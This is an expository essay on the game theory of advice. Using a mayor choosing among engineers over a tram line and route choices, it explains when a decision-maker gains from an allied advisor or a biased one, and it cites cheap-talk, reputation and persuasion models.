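# When a decision-maker should prefer an advisor who disagrees

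## Why an ally is usually the better advisor

The economics of advice deals with decision-makers who can consult someone better informed. The advisor usually cares about the outcome too, so the decision-maker has to consider what the advisor wants as well as what the advisor knows.

A mayor must decide whether her city should build a tram line. She expects the line to do slightly more good than harm, so she would build it without further information, but she lacks a reliable idea of the cost. Three engineers know the cost equally well, and she has time to hear only one. The first values the tram exactly as she does. The second values it a little less and would want it only if the cost were lower than usual. The third owns a shop on the street that construction would close, and he would accept the tram only at a very low price.

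The standard advice to the mayor, called the ally principle, is to rely on the available agent whose preferences are closest to the mayor's own. Political scientists know the rule mainly from models in which a legislature hands authority to a government agency. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) reviews this literature and reports that the principle holds when the candidates know all the relevant facts and differ only in what they want, but can fail when they differ in competence or are unsure of the facts. Tests on real legislatures have had mixed results. Nobody has a good measure of what agencies want, so most researchers have instead checked whether legislatures delegate more when one party controls both branches of government, assuming that allies are easier to appoint under a united government.

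The case for choosing an ally as an advisor follows from two short models, one for decisions about how much to do and one for yes-or-no decisions.

### Terms

The mayor is the decision-maker, and the engineer she asks is the advisor. Her prior leaning is the option she would choose without advice, which here is to build. An advisor has a preference bias if he would want a different choice from hers even if they both knew all the facts, as the shop owner does. He and the mayor have a difference of opinion if they would want the same choice once they knew the facts, but currently expect those facts to be different. For example, an engineer who has seen other tram projects overrun, and has not yet costed this line, may expect it to be too expensive but support it as soon as he sees a low price. An ally shares both her preferences and her prior beliefs.

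"Biased against" can mean at least three things, and the models of advice disagree partly because they use different meanings. An advisor may be biased against the mayor's interests, meaning he would steer her to a choice that full information would show to be worse for her. Any preference bias does this to some degree, whichever way it points, so an engineer whose firm hopes to lay the rails is as dangerous to her as the shop owner. An advisor may instead be biased against her prior leaning, which makes him a contrarian advisor. A conformist advisor leans the same way as she does, but more strongly. Or an advisor may be biased against a particular proposal, the tram, whatever the mayor thinks of it.

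These descriptions are easy to confuse because the shop owner fits all of them. If the mayor were replaced by one who mildly dislikes trams, the shop owner would become a conformist, though he would be just as hostile to the proposal. The engineer who merely expects an overrun opposes the first mayor's leaning but has no interests opposed to hers.

What an advisor can do with his knowledge also matters. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into two families. In one, advisors hold verifiable evidence, such as a contractor's signed tender, which they can withhold but cannot forge. In the other, they have only cheap talk, messages that are free to send and that nobody can check. The engineers in the two models below have only cheap talk, so each can say whatever he likes about the cost.

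The mayor interprets his words with Bayes' rule, which weighs a message by how often the advisor would send it in each possible situation. Suppose she gives even odds that the tram will be cheap, and knows that a certain engineer recommends building in 90% of the cases where it is cheap and 30% of the cases where it is expensive. After she hears "build", the chance of a cheap tram is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

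After "don't build," the same calculation gives 0.125. She would learn nothing from an engineer who always recommends building, so her estimate would stay at 0.5.

A credible message is still useless if it can't change the decision. If the mayor wants the tram so badly that she would build at any chance above 0.1, she builds after either message from the first engineer, even though she believes him and changes her estimate a lot. An advisor can therefore fail either because his message isn't credible or because it doesn't affect the decision.

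### Decisions about how much

Many decisions are about a quantity, such as how much to spend or how large a dose to give. Most theory of advice on such decisions starts from *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which Crawford and Sobel asked how much an expert with a known preference bias can communicate through cheap talk alone.

*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) has a small example that illustrates most of the idea. The right decision is 0, ½ or 1, each equally likely. The expert knows which, and wants the decision-maker to choose a number ⅓ higher than the right one. Suppose the decision-maker believed everything he said. When the right decision is 0, an honest report would lead her to choose 0, which is ⅓ below the number he wants, while claiming ½ would lead her to choose ½, which is only ⅙ above it. So he would lie, and since she can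 work this out too, she cannot simply believe him when he says ½.

The decision-maker can still believe a coarser report. The expert says either "zero" or "more than zero", and if she hears "more than zero" she chooses ¾, the average of the two remaining values. When the truth is 0, a lie would lead her to choose ¾, which misses his target by 5/12. Telling the truth would miss it by less, so he is honest. She can believe him because the message is too vague to let him exaggerate by a little.

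Crawford and Sobel showed that this pattern is general. Let the right decision x be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The decision-maker chooses a number y and loses (y − x)², so large misses hurt disproportionately. The advisor loses (y − x − b)², where b is his bias: he always wants her to go higher than she should by b. In equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither party would gain by changing alone, the advisor in effect cuts the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and reports only which interval x is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one; the theorem stands.)

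The number of possible intervals depends on b. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, sets out the algebra for this version of the model. When the decision-maker hears an interval, she chooses its midpoint as her best guess. An advisor who sees that x lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between naming the lower one and the upper one, because otherwise advisors who saw values just to one side of the boundary would switch messages. His target is x + b, so that point must lie halfway between the two midpoints, which requires the upper interval to be exactly 4b longer than the lower one.

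Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one beneath it. With N intervals, these increments use up 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = 2N(N − 1)b of the available length of 1, and something must be left over for the shortest interval. The advisor can use N intervals only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1,

and the most informative equilibrium has the largest N that passes this test. The decision-maker's expected loss is then the uncertainty that remains inside the intervals:

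1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is her loss if the N intervals were equal in length. The second is the extra loss from their being unequal, since a long interval at the top leaves her guessing over a wide range.

With b = 0.05, three intervals pass the test (2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6) and four do not (2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2). The boundaries fall at about 0.13 and 0.47, and her expected loss is about 0.016. With b = 0.1, only two intervals fit, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1, and her expected loss is about 0.031. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) get the same loss, 37/1200, in *Noisy talk*. With no advice, she would choose ½ every time, and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. Once b reaches ¼, two intervals no longer fit, and the advisor can tell her nothing. An ally has b = 0, so he can report x exactly and she loses nothing.

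The decision-maker knows the advisor's bias, b, and allows for it, so her choices are right on average. Her loss comes from the information he cannot convey. Ottaviani compares advice with delegation. If she let the advisor choose, he would choose x + b every time and she would lose b². At b = 0.1 that is 0.01, about a third of what she loses by listening to him and choosing for herself. The vagueness of his advice hurts the advisor too. His expected loss is hers plus b², so in this version of the model he would commit to telling the truth if he could.

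The figures above are the best that this kind of cheap talk can achieve. There are also less informative equilibria, including one in which the advisor says anything and the decision-maker ignores it. Crawford and Sobel argued, under some further assumptions, that before the advisor learns x, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. They also proved that if the parties settle on that equilibrium, the decision-maker does better the closer the advisor's preferences are to hers, which is the ally principle for advice about quantities.

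### Decisions between yes and no

The mayor's question is different because she can only build or not build. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) begins with a model that fits her case closely. If she does not build, she and the advisor both get a payoff of 0. If she builds, she gets p + ε and the advisor gets a + ε, where p is her own inclination towards the project and a is the advisor's. Everyone knows p and a, but only the advisor knows ε, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −t and t. The mayor has p > 0, so without advice she builds and expects to get p. She also has p < t, since otherwise no news could be bad enough to stop her and asking would be pointless.

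An advisor who expects the mayor to follow him says "build" whenever the project is good for him, which means whenever ε is at least −a. This happens with probability (t + a)/2t, and the average value of ε in those cases is (t − a)/2. If the mayor does follow him, her expected payoff is the probability of "build" multiplied by what the tram is then worth to her:

(1/2t) × [p(t + a) + ½(t² − a²)].

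The derivative of her payoff with respect to a is (p − a)/2t, which is positive when a is below p and negative when a is above p. Her payoff is therefore highest at a = p, so she should choose the ally. This is because she wants the tram exactly when ε is at least −p, and only the advisor with a = p uses that cutoff.

If t = 1 and p = 0.2, the three engineers' values of a are 0.2 for the ally, 0 for the engineer who cares a little less for the tram, and −0.4 for the shop owner.

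| Advisor | Says "build" when ε is at least | How often he says it | Average worth of the tram to the mayor when he does | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, a = 0.2 | −0.2 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Less keen, a = 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Shop owner, a = −0.4 | 0.4 | 30% | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| No advice (she always builds) | – | – | 0.2 | 0.20 |

A "build" from the shop owner is better news than a "build" from either of the other two advisors, but he rarely says it, and she would have built without it. Only his "don't build" changes her decision, and he says it too often. When ε lies between −0.2 and 0.4, which is 30% of the time, he advises against a tram that would have benefited her by 0.3 on average. This lowers her expected payoff by 0.09, which is the whole difference between him and the ally. She is still better off following his advice, because the trams he opposes would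 give her a slightly negative payoff on average, −0.1.

An advisor more hostile than this soon stops being useful. If a is below 2p − t, which is −0.6 with these numbers, the mayor ignores him. Take an engineer with a = −0.7, who would support the tram only when ε was above 0.7. Even if she took his "don't build" as sincere, she would learn only that ε was between −1 and 0.7. The tram would still be worth 0.05 to her on average, so she would build it. An over-enthusiastic advisor becomes useless for a different reason. As a rises towards t, he recommends building in nearly every case, until at a = 1 he always does and she learns nothing from him.

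Between these extremes, the direction of the bias makes no difference in this model, so contrarians have no particular advantage or disadvantage. Rearranging the payoff formula shows that an advisor with bias a lowers the mayor's payoff by (a − p)²/4t compared with an ally. A conformist with a = 0.8 is therefore as bad for her as the shop owner.

In a yes-or-no decision, the loss from disagreement grows with the square of the distance between advisor and decision-maker, so a mild disagreement does little harm. The less keen engineer gives the mayor 0.35, compared with 0.36 from the ally. The two would recommend different things only when ε lies between −0.2 and 0, and in those cases the tram hardly matters to her. A small bias does more harm in decisions about quantity. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the loss for small biases is roughly proportional to the bias, at about b/3, because even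 a slight conflict makes every message the advisor sends less precise. So in a yes-or-no decision the ally is only slightly better than an advisor who nearly agrees with the mayor, and a modest advantage of some other kind would be enough to reverse the choice.

Letterie and Swank note that their result still holds if ε is not uniformly distributed, or if the advisor does not know ε exactly but knows more about it than the mayor does. It also holds if the advisor charges a fee, provided the fee does not depend on the outcome and the advice is worth more than it costs. As in the model of quantities, there is also an equilibrium in which the mayor ignores the advice. They set it aside, observing that even a tiny chance of the mayor following the advice would restore the informative equilibrium.

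### Where the argument can break

Both models treat the advisor as one person with one set of wishes. Jo drops this assumption for delegation. In Jo's model, a subordinate drafts the policy, and his boss can overrule him but loses something by doing so. The boss therefore tolerates small departures from the policy he prefers, and the subordinate takes advantage of that. If the subordinate wants more than the legislature does, the legislature can get exactly the policy it wants by appointing a boss who wants less than it does, where the difference equals the departure he will tolerate. An agency headed by the legislature's perfect ally would produce a policy that is worse for the legislature.

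Three other assumptions matter more for the choice of an advisor. One is that the engineers already know the cost when the mayor comes to them. If finding out took months of work, the mayor would also have to consider which engineer would do it, and one who disagrees with her may have the stronger reason to.

The advisor also speaks to one listener, who can act on what she hears. When Letterie and Swank add a parliament that must approve the project, the mayor may do better with an advisor whose views are closer than hers to parliament's.

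Finally, the mayor hears one advisor and has no other source of information. Extra information can change what an advisor is willing to say, and can leave the decision-maker worse off. In Moreno de Barreda's three-value example, she loses 1/24, about 0.042, when she relies on the biased expert alone. If she also has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, the expert can no longer be honest even about zero, because he expects the clue to pull her back towards the truth if he exaggerates. She then has only the clue to rely on, and loses about 0.071. Letterie and Swank conjectured that their conclusions would still hold if the decision-maker could consult several advisors, but left that case to later work.

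## Why a recommendation against an advisor's known bias carries weight

A recommendation against an advisor's known bias, like the shop owner's rare "build", is stronger evidence than the same recommendation from a neutral advisor, because the biased advisor makes it only when the facts clearly support it. This suggests that a biased advisor could be more useful to a decision-maker than a neutral one.

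Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, examined how a rational decision-maker should use imperfect advice, assuming only that she wants the best outcome she can get. He found that, under certain reasonable circumstances, she should seek out sources likely to agree with her (selective exposure) or gather support for an option she already favours ("bolstering"). Psychological theories of decision-making had assumed such habits, and Calvert derived some of them from rational choice. His results do not require biased advice to be cheaper or more pleasant to hear than neutral advice.

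### A worked example

Suppose the mayor has decided to build and must choose between two routes, A and B, one of which is better. The two possible mistakes are equally bad, so she wants the best chance of being right. Before taking advice, she puts the probability that A is better at 0.65. A ground survey will produce evidence in one of four grades, from 1, which strongly favours A, to 4, which strongly favours B.

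| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if A is better | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability if B is better | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If an engineer showed her the grade itself, his leaning would not matter. On grade 3 she would compare 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13 for A with 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105 for B, and would still choose A, even though the survey mildly favours B. She would switch to B only on grade 4 (0.065 for A against 0.14 for B).

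But the engineer tells her only "A" or "B", not the grade. Letterie and Swank defend this assumption by arguing that a yes-or-no message suits a yes-or-no decision. She does know how much evidence he needs to recommend B. A neutral engineer recommends B on grades 3 and 4, a pro-A engineer only on grade 4, and an anti-A engineer on every grade except 1.

| Advisor | How often he says "B" | Her belief in A after "A" | Her belief in A after "B" | How often she chooses correctly |
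|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 65% |
| Neutral | 44% | 0.81 | 0.44 | 70% |
| Pro-A | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.32 | 72.5% |
| Anti-A | 70.5% | 0.88 | 0.55 | 65% |

If she follows the pro-A engineer, she chooses correctly when A is better and he says "A" (0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585) or when B is better and he says "B" (0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14), a total of 72.5%. Following the neutral engineer gives her 70%. Their advice differs only on grade 3, where the neutral engineer recommends B although A is still slightly more likely to be right.

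A recommendation of A is most convincing when it comes from the engineer who is biased against A. It raises the decision-maker's belief in A from 0.65 to 0.88, but she would have chosen A anyway. When he recommends B, as he usually does, her belief in A falls only to 0.55, so she still chooses A. She is therefore right 65% of the time, the same as without his advice. If she always followed his recommendation, she would be right only 57.5% of the time.

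### Changing a belief and changing a decision

The anti-A engineer's messages are credible but useless, because none can move the mayor's belief past 0.5, the point at which she would switch routes. The pro-A engineer's "A" is weak evidence, and he is useful only in the 20.5% of cases in which he says "B".

The line is at 0.5 because she must choose one route or the other. Suppose she instead had to pick a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget to spend on preparing route A. Her loss would be the square of the distance between her number and the truth (1 if A is better, 0 if B is). She would then set the number equal to her belief, and any message that moved her belief would improve her choice. Her expected loss would be about 0.228 without advice, 0.205 with the anti-A engineer's advice, 0.199 with the pro-A engineer's and 0.194 with the neutral engineer's. So the anti-A engineer's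 advice has some value when she can adjust by degrees, although it has none when she has to pick a route. The neutral engineer becomes the best of the three.

The ranking also depends on her prior. If her prior for A is 0.35, she leans towards B and the ranking reverses. The anti-A engineer now gives her a 72.5% chance of choosing correctly, the neutral engineer still gives her 70%, and the pro-A engineer leaves her at 65%. His rare recommendation of B would raise her belief in B to 0.88, but she would have chosen B anyway.

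The neutral engineer is best for any prior between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.5, her chance of choosing correctly is 70% if she asks him and 65% if she asks either of the others. The pro-A engineer is best between 0.6 and 0.8, and the anti-A engineer is best between 0.2 and 0.4. Below 0.2 or above 0.8, no single survey could change her mind, so it doesn't matter whom she asks.

### Which direction of bias Calvert's result favours

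Calvert's terms, selective exposure and bolstering, suggest consulting sources that share the decision-maker's leaning. Letterie and Swank interpret him this way, citing him for the conclusion that a policy maker who wants information should ask someone whose predisposition is close to her own. Their model extends his by adding an advisor who chooses his words strategically.

On this reading, his result is a form of the ally principle. The pro-A engineer is biased compared with a neutral engineer but not compared with the mayor. He recommends B only on grade 4, which is also when she would choose B if she could see the survey herself. No advisor with only this survey could give her better than 72.5%. An engineer who recommended A even on grade 4 would tell her nothing, like the over-enthusiastic advisor in the tram model.

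Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, reads Calvert as supporting biased advice more generally and applies the idea to three historical foreign-policy decisions. She argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased advisor can alert a leader to the harm a proposal would do, and that a neutral advisor cannot provide this information.

The example supports part of Myers's argument. If the mayor's prior for A is 0.75, she has a 75% chance of being right on her own. The neutral engineer's "B" would not change her mind, so his advice does not improve her chance. The pro-A engineer's "B" would change her mind, and his advice raises her chance to 77.5%. But the warning Myers describes comes from a natural supporter of the proposal, and it matters most to a leader who also supports it. Surprise alone does not make advice useful. The anti-A engineer's "A" would also surprise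 the mayor, but it would not change her decision.

### Equally informed or equally accurate

One result appears to contradict this. In *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent in the Presence of Biased Information*, Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz (2020) studied someone who consults several sources, such as news outlets or friends on a social network, to find out which of two things is true. They proved that she makes the fewest mistakes with sources that are "fully biased" against the more likely answer. In the mayor's case, these would be engineers who always say "B" when B is better and sometimes say "B" when A is better.

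The three engineers in the four-grade example have the same survey but differ in how often they are wrong. With a prior of 0.65, the pro-A engineer names the wrong route 27.5% of the time, the neutral engineer 30% and the anti-A engineer 42.5%. Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz instead compare sources that are wrong equally often. An engineer biased against the likelier route can match the others' error rate only if he has better information than they do.

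*Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024) uses a simpler model with two sources that have opposite biases. Each source reports the truth when it has information and names its favourite answer when it has none. In this model, a rational person does better with the source that favours the answer she leans towards, unless the opposing source is sufficiently more reliable.

The mayor can work out how much more reliable the anti-A source has to be. Suppose the pro-A source lacks information a fraction u of the time and the anti-A source a fraction v. The pro-A source misleads her only when it lacks information and B is better, which happens 0.35u of the time. The anti-A source misleads her 0.65v of the time. She should choose the anti-A source only if it misleads her less often, which requires v to be less than about 54% of u (0.35/0.65).

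So with only one source, equalising the error rates makes the direction of bias irrelevant. The advantage that Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz found appears when she consults more than one. Let p be the probability of the likelier answer, r the error rate of each source, and n the number of sources, all of them independent. If every source is fully biased against the likelier answer, a single report in favour of that answer settles the matter, since none of them would ever say it falsely. She goes wrong only if the likelier answer is true and every source misreports it. The probability of that is

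p(r/p)ⁿ.

By the same reasoning, with sources fully biased towards the likelier answer it is

(1 − p)(r/(1 − p))ⁿ.

Both formulas apply when the result is small enough for the sources to be worth following. Both equal r when n = 1, but the first falls faster as n increases. If p = 0.65 and r = 0.3, an anti-A source makes all its mistakes in the 65% of cases where A is better, so it is wrong in 46% of those cases. A pro-A source makes the same number of mistakes, but all in the 35% of cases where B is better, so it is wrong in 86% of those. Two anti-A sources are much less likely to both be wrong when A is better than two pro-A sources are when B is better.

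The remaining question is whether having several advisors would be enough to favour contrarians if all had evidence of the same quality. In the upper half of the table, each engineer has his own independent survey, like the one in the four-grade example. In the lower half, every source is wrong 30% of the time and the biased ones are fully biased. The percentages are the mayor's chance of choosing correctly if she starts from a prior of 0.65 and makes the best use of what she hears.

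| | Pro-A | Neutral | Anti-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good evidence, one advisor | 72.5% | 70% | 65% |
| Equally good evidence, two advisors | 75.1% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| Equally good evidence, three advisors | 75.5% | 78.4% | 76.5% |
| Equal error rates, one source | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Equal error rates, two sources | 74.3% | 76.3% | 86.2% |
| Equal error rates, three sources | 78.0% | 78.4% | 93.6% |

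Consulting more than one anti-A engineer does help, because two who say "B" can persuade her when one could not. Three anti-A engineers are slightly better than three pro-A engineers, but with four of each, the pro-A engineers are narrowly ahead again. Neutral engineers beat both groups whenever she consults two or three. The large advantage for contrarians therefore requires both of the paper's conditions, several sources and equal error rates.

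Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz report that, for five sources with p = 0.6 and r = 0.3, sources fully biased against the likelier answer lead to a mistake about 2% of the time, compared with about 16.5% for unbiased ones. This advantage depends heavily on the sources being independent. They assume that a person who knows her own contacts, but not how those contacts are connected, will treat them as independent. If five outlets repeat the same story, they provide only as much information as one, and the direction of their bias no longer matters.

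If a decision-maker knows that her advisors are equally informed, she should ask one who shares her leaning. If she knows only that several independent advisors have equally good track records, she should prefer those who lean against her, since they must have known more to do as well as the others.

### How like-minded advice can preserve a mistake

Choosing a like-minded advisor gives the mayor the best chance of being right about the route, but it can also entrench her existing beliefs. *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (Suen 2004) starts from the same observation as the four-grade example. Someone with a strong prior needs strong evidence to change her mind, so an advisor who recommends the alternative too readily is of little use to her. She chooses a like-minded advisor instead, and if he gives only coarse advice, it will usually reinforce what she already believes.

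The pro-A engineer says "A" 79.5% of the time, and when he does, the mayor's belief rises from 0.65 to 0.74. The other 20.5% of the time he says "B", and her belief falls by much more, to 0.32. She is not making an error, because her belief stays at 0.65 on average. Still, most people in her position end up more confident than before.

Suen argues that this can polarise opinion. Suppose a councillor starts at 0.35 and asks the anti-A engineer, who is the best advisor for her. Both engineers read the same survey. On grades 2 and 3, the pro-A engineer says "A" and the anti-A engineer says "B", so the mayor's belief in A rises to 0.74 and the councillor's falls to 0.26. The gap between the two women's beliefs grows from 0.30 to 0.47, even though both interpreted their advice correctly. One of those two grades comes up half the time, whichever route is better.

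If both had asked the neutral engineer, both would have followed his advice and chosen the same route every time. Each would have been 2.5 percentage points less accurate.

The effect can last if advice costs money. Suppose B is the better route. The pro-A engineer will still say "A" 60% of the time, which leaves the mayor with a belief of 0.74 that A is better. The first survey was worth 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, but a second, independent survey would be worth only 3.2, because she is now surer of A and less likely to change her mind. If she commissions it anyway and hears "A" again, her belief reaches 0.81, and no single further survey could change her choice.

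If she judges each survey separately and each costs her something, she stops there. When B is better, two surveys have a 36% chance of leaving her in this position. If a survey costs more than 3.2 points of accuracy are worth to her, she stops after the first "A", and the chance of a permanent mistake is 60%. If surveys were free, she would have no reason to stop and would eventually discover that B was better. Suen likewise concludes that like-minded advice slows learning, and that the resulting bias can become permanent when information is costly.

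### When the decision-maker does not know the bias

So far, the mayor has known exactly which way each engineer leans. If she has to work it out, her mistakes about the facts can lead her to trust the wrong engineer. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who judge a source's accuracy by comparing its reports with their own reasoning. They show that small biases in that reasoning can produce large differences in which sources people trust. The disagreements can be about as large when people see diverse sources as when they see only sources on their own side.

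An advisor who knows that others suspect him of bias may also change what he says. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. A racist would also advise against it. If the social scientist says what he thinks, the policy maker will think he is more likely to be racist and discount his advice in future. He may therefore recommend a policy he believes is wrong, even if he cares only about the quality of the policy maker's decisions.

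In Morris's model, the truth is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The advisor sees a signal that is correct with probability γ, then reports 0 or 1 to the decision-maker. She then chooses a number. Her loss is the square of the distance between that number and the truth, so she chooses her estimate of the probability that the truth is 1. With probability λ the advisor is good and wants what she wants. Otherwise he is bad and wants her to choose as high a number as possible. After choosing, she learns the truth, revises her opinion of the advisor, and consults him about a second, separate decision.

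In the second decision nobody has a reputation left to protect. In the informative equilibrium, the good advisor reports his signal honestly and the bad advisor always says 1. A report of 0 can only have come from a good advisor, so it carries its full weight and she chooses 1 − γ. After a report of 1, she chooses

(1 − λ + λγ)/(2 − λ).

Without advice, she would choose 0.5. If γ = 0.8, a report of 0 leads her to choose 0.2, however suspicious she is of the advisor. A report of 1 leads her to choose 0.8 if she is certain that he is good, but only 0.6 if she thinks there is an even chance that he is bad. Suspicion therefore weakens only the recommendation that agrees with the suspected bias.

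The first decision is different because the advisor wants her to listen to him the second time. Suppose λ = 0.5, and she expects good advisors to be honest and bad ones always to say 1. If the advisor says 0, she becomes certain that he is good. If he says 1 and the truth turns out to be 1, the chance that he is good falls from 0.5 to 0.44, because a good advisor would sometimes have seen a wrong signal and said 0, which a bad one never does. If he says 1 and is wrong, it falls to 0.17. So saying 1 damages his reputation even when he is right. Morris proves that this holds in every informative equilibrium.

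A good advisor who sees a 1 must therefore choose between helping her now and keeping her trust for later. With these numbers, he does better to lie once the second decision matters about twelve times as much as the first. When good advisors lie in this way, she can no longer completely trust a report of 0, the recommendation against the suspected bias. If half of the good advisors who see a 1 report 0, and bad advisors still say 1, a report of 0 leads her to choose 0.4 instead of 0.2, so it has lost most of its weight.

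If good advisors care enough about their reputations, the decision-maker learns nothing from the advice. As good advisors say 0 more often to distinguish themselves from bad ones, saying 1 does more damage to an advisor's reputation, and the decision-maker is less inclined to believe it. Bad advisors then have less reason to say 1 and start saying 0 too, so the good advisors no longer stand out.

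In Morris's model, advisors' concern for their reputation can help or hurt the decision-maker. Bad advisors give less biased advice in the first decision because they fear losing her trust, and what she learns about an advisor helps her interpret his advice in the second. But good advisors also withhold honest advice, and any of these three effects can be the largest. If the loss of honest advice outweighs the two benefits, she would like to promise not to hold the first recommendation against the advisor, but such a promise is hard to keep.

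The kind of bias the decision-maker suspects also matters. In an earlier draft, Morris (1997) compared several sorts of bad advisor. If the bad advisors are well informed and lean in a known direction, good advisors always have a reputational reason to lie. If the bad ones are honest but poorly informed, good advisors have that reason only when their signal is very surprising, such as good news about an investment that sounds crazy. If the bad ones have different preferences but no consistent leaning, good advisors protect their reputations by telling the truth.

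Concern for reputation does not always push an honest advisor away from the recommendation a biased one would make. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, identify circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the politically incorrect position to improve their reputations. A decision-maker who is unsure of an advisor's bias therefore cannot assume that a recommendation against that bias is sincere, and cannot always tell which way concern for reputation has pushed the advisor.

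## Advice that must convince a third party

The engineer biased against route A was useless to the mayor when she alone made the choice, but he may become useful if the city council also has to agree.

Suppose the council's deciding vote belongs to the councillor who puts the probability that A is better at 0.35. Without further evidence, she will vote for B. The city builds A only if the mayor proposes it and the council approves. The engineers have the same four-grade survey as before. The mayor picks one engineer, who says "A" or "B" in public, and everyone knows which way that engineer leans.

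| Advisor | How often the mayor expects him to say "A" | Council's belief in A after "A" | Route built after "A" | Mayor's estimate of the chance of a correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-A | 79.5% | 0.45 | B | 35% |
| Neutral | 56% | 0.56 | A | 70% |
| Anti-A | 29.5% | 0.68 | A | 57.5% |

The pro-A engineer was the mayor's best advisor when she decided alone. But he endorses A so readily that his endorsement raises the council's belief in A only to 0.45, so the council votes for B whatever he says. If the anti-A engineer endorses A, the council votes for A.

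The anti-A engineer rarely says "A", however. When he says "B", the mayor still thinks A is slightly more likely to be the better route, but she can't get it built. With this council she does better with the neutral engineer, whose "A" is just persuasive enough and comes almost twice as often. If the council had started with a 0.25 probability that A was better, the neutral engineer's "A" would have raised it only to 0.44, which is too low to win the vote. Only the anti-A engineer's "A" would have won it, by raising the probability to 0.57. So the mayor should choose an engineer who disagrees with her only as much as it takes to convince the council.

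### How far to move from an ally

Letterie and Swank reach the same conclusion when they add a parliament to their model of a yes-or-no project. In the tram example, the city council takes the parliament's place. The mayor and the council now agree about the facts but differ in how much they want the tram. The tram is still worth p + ε to the mayor and a + ε to the engineer, who alone knows ε. It is worth m + ε to the median member of the council, whose vote decides. The council leans against building (m < 0), so without advice the tram is not built and the mayor gets 0.

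When the engineer says "build", ε is (t − a)/2 on average, so the council approves if m + (t − a)/2 is at least 0. The mayor's ally has a = p, and his word is enough if

m ≥ (p − t)/2.

If the council is more hostile than that, she has to give up her ally. When everyone knows m, her best choice is the keenest engineer the council will still follow, with a = t + 2m. The table uses the earlier values, t = 1 and p = 0.2.

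| Council's leaning, m | Advisor she should choose | How often he says "build" | Mayor's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 or higher | Her ally, a = 0.2 | 60% | 0.36 |
| −0.5 | Less keen engineer, a = 0 | 50% | 0.35 |
| −0.7 | Shop owner, a = −0.4 | 30% | 0.27 |
| −0.85 | Very hostile engineer, a = −0.7 | 15% | 0.16 |

The shop owner is no more useful to her as an advisor than when she decided alone, but a council at −0.7 would ignore her ally's endorsement, so the alternative to relying on the shop owner is now no tram. She would have ignored the engineer in the last row if the decision had been hers, but his "build" recommendation is useful now that she needs the council's approval.

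The chosen advisor is always less hostile than the council. The shop owner endorses any tram with ε above 0.4, while a council at −0.7 wants only those above 0.7. The council follows his advice because the trams he endorses are good enough on average, although half of them fall below 0.7.

This gives the council a reason to exaggerate its hostility, as Letterie and Swank point out. A council at −0.5 that follows the less keen engineer gains nothing on average from the trams it approves. If it convinced the mayor that it was at −0.7, she would send the shop owner, and the council's expected payoff would rise from 0 to 0.06. The mayor's advantage comes from being the only one who can consult an engineer. If a council at −0.5 hired its own engineer, it would choose one who shared its leaning, and the mayor's expected payoff would fall from 0.35 to 0.24.

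Usually she doesn't know exactly how hostile the council is. Letterie and Swank let m fall anywhere between mᵉ − e and mᵉ + e with equal probability, where mᵉ is the average and e measures the uncertainty. She keeps her ally if his word would convince even the most hostile council in that range, which requires mᵉ − e ≥ (p − t)/2. Otherwise she chooses a to maximise what she gets from an approved recommendation multiplied by the chance of approval:

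(1/2t) × [p(t + a) + ½(t² − a²)] × [mᵉ + e + ½(t − a)]/2e.

They conclude that she should choose an advisor who is keener on the tram if she is keener on it herself, if the council is less hostile on average, or if she is less sure how hostile it is. They argue that in the last case the vote depends more on the council's unknown mood and less on who is speaking, so a hostile advisor helps her less.

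The result about uncertainty needs a correction. The last factor in the formula, the probability of approval, can exceed 1 when e is small. Capping it at 1 reverses the effect of a little uncertainty. With an average leaning of −0.5, the mayor's best advisor has a = 0 if she knows the council's leaning exactly, −0.2 if it could be 0.1 higher or lower, and −0.4 if it could be 0.2 higher or lower. She chooses a more hostile advisor to be sure of the vote. Beyond that point, making sure of the vote is no longer worthwhile, and Letterie and Swank's reasoning applies. If the council's leaning could be 0.3 higher or lower, her best advisor has a = −0.37, and she accepts a 19% risk of losing the vote after he says "build".

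### Politicians who act against type

Politicians sometimes carry out policies they have long opposed. Richard Nixon, a committed anti-communist, opened relations with communist China in the early 1970s. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, explain such cases by supposing that politicians in office know more than voters about what a policy will achieve. The politician is then both the decision-maker and the informed party, and the voters need convincing.

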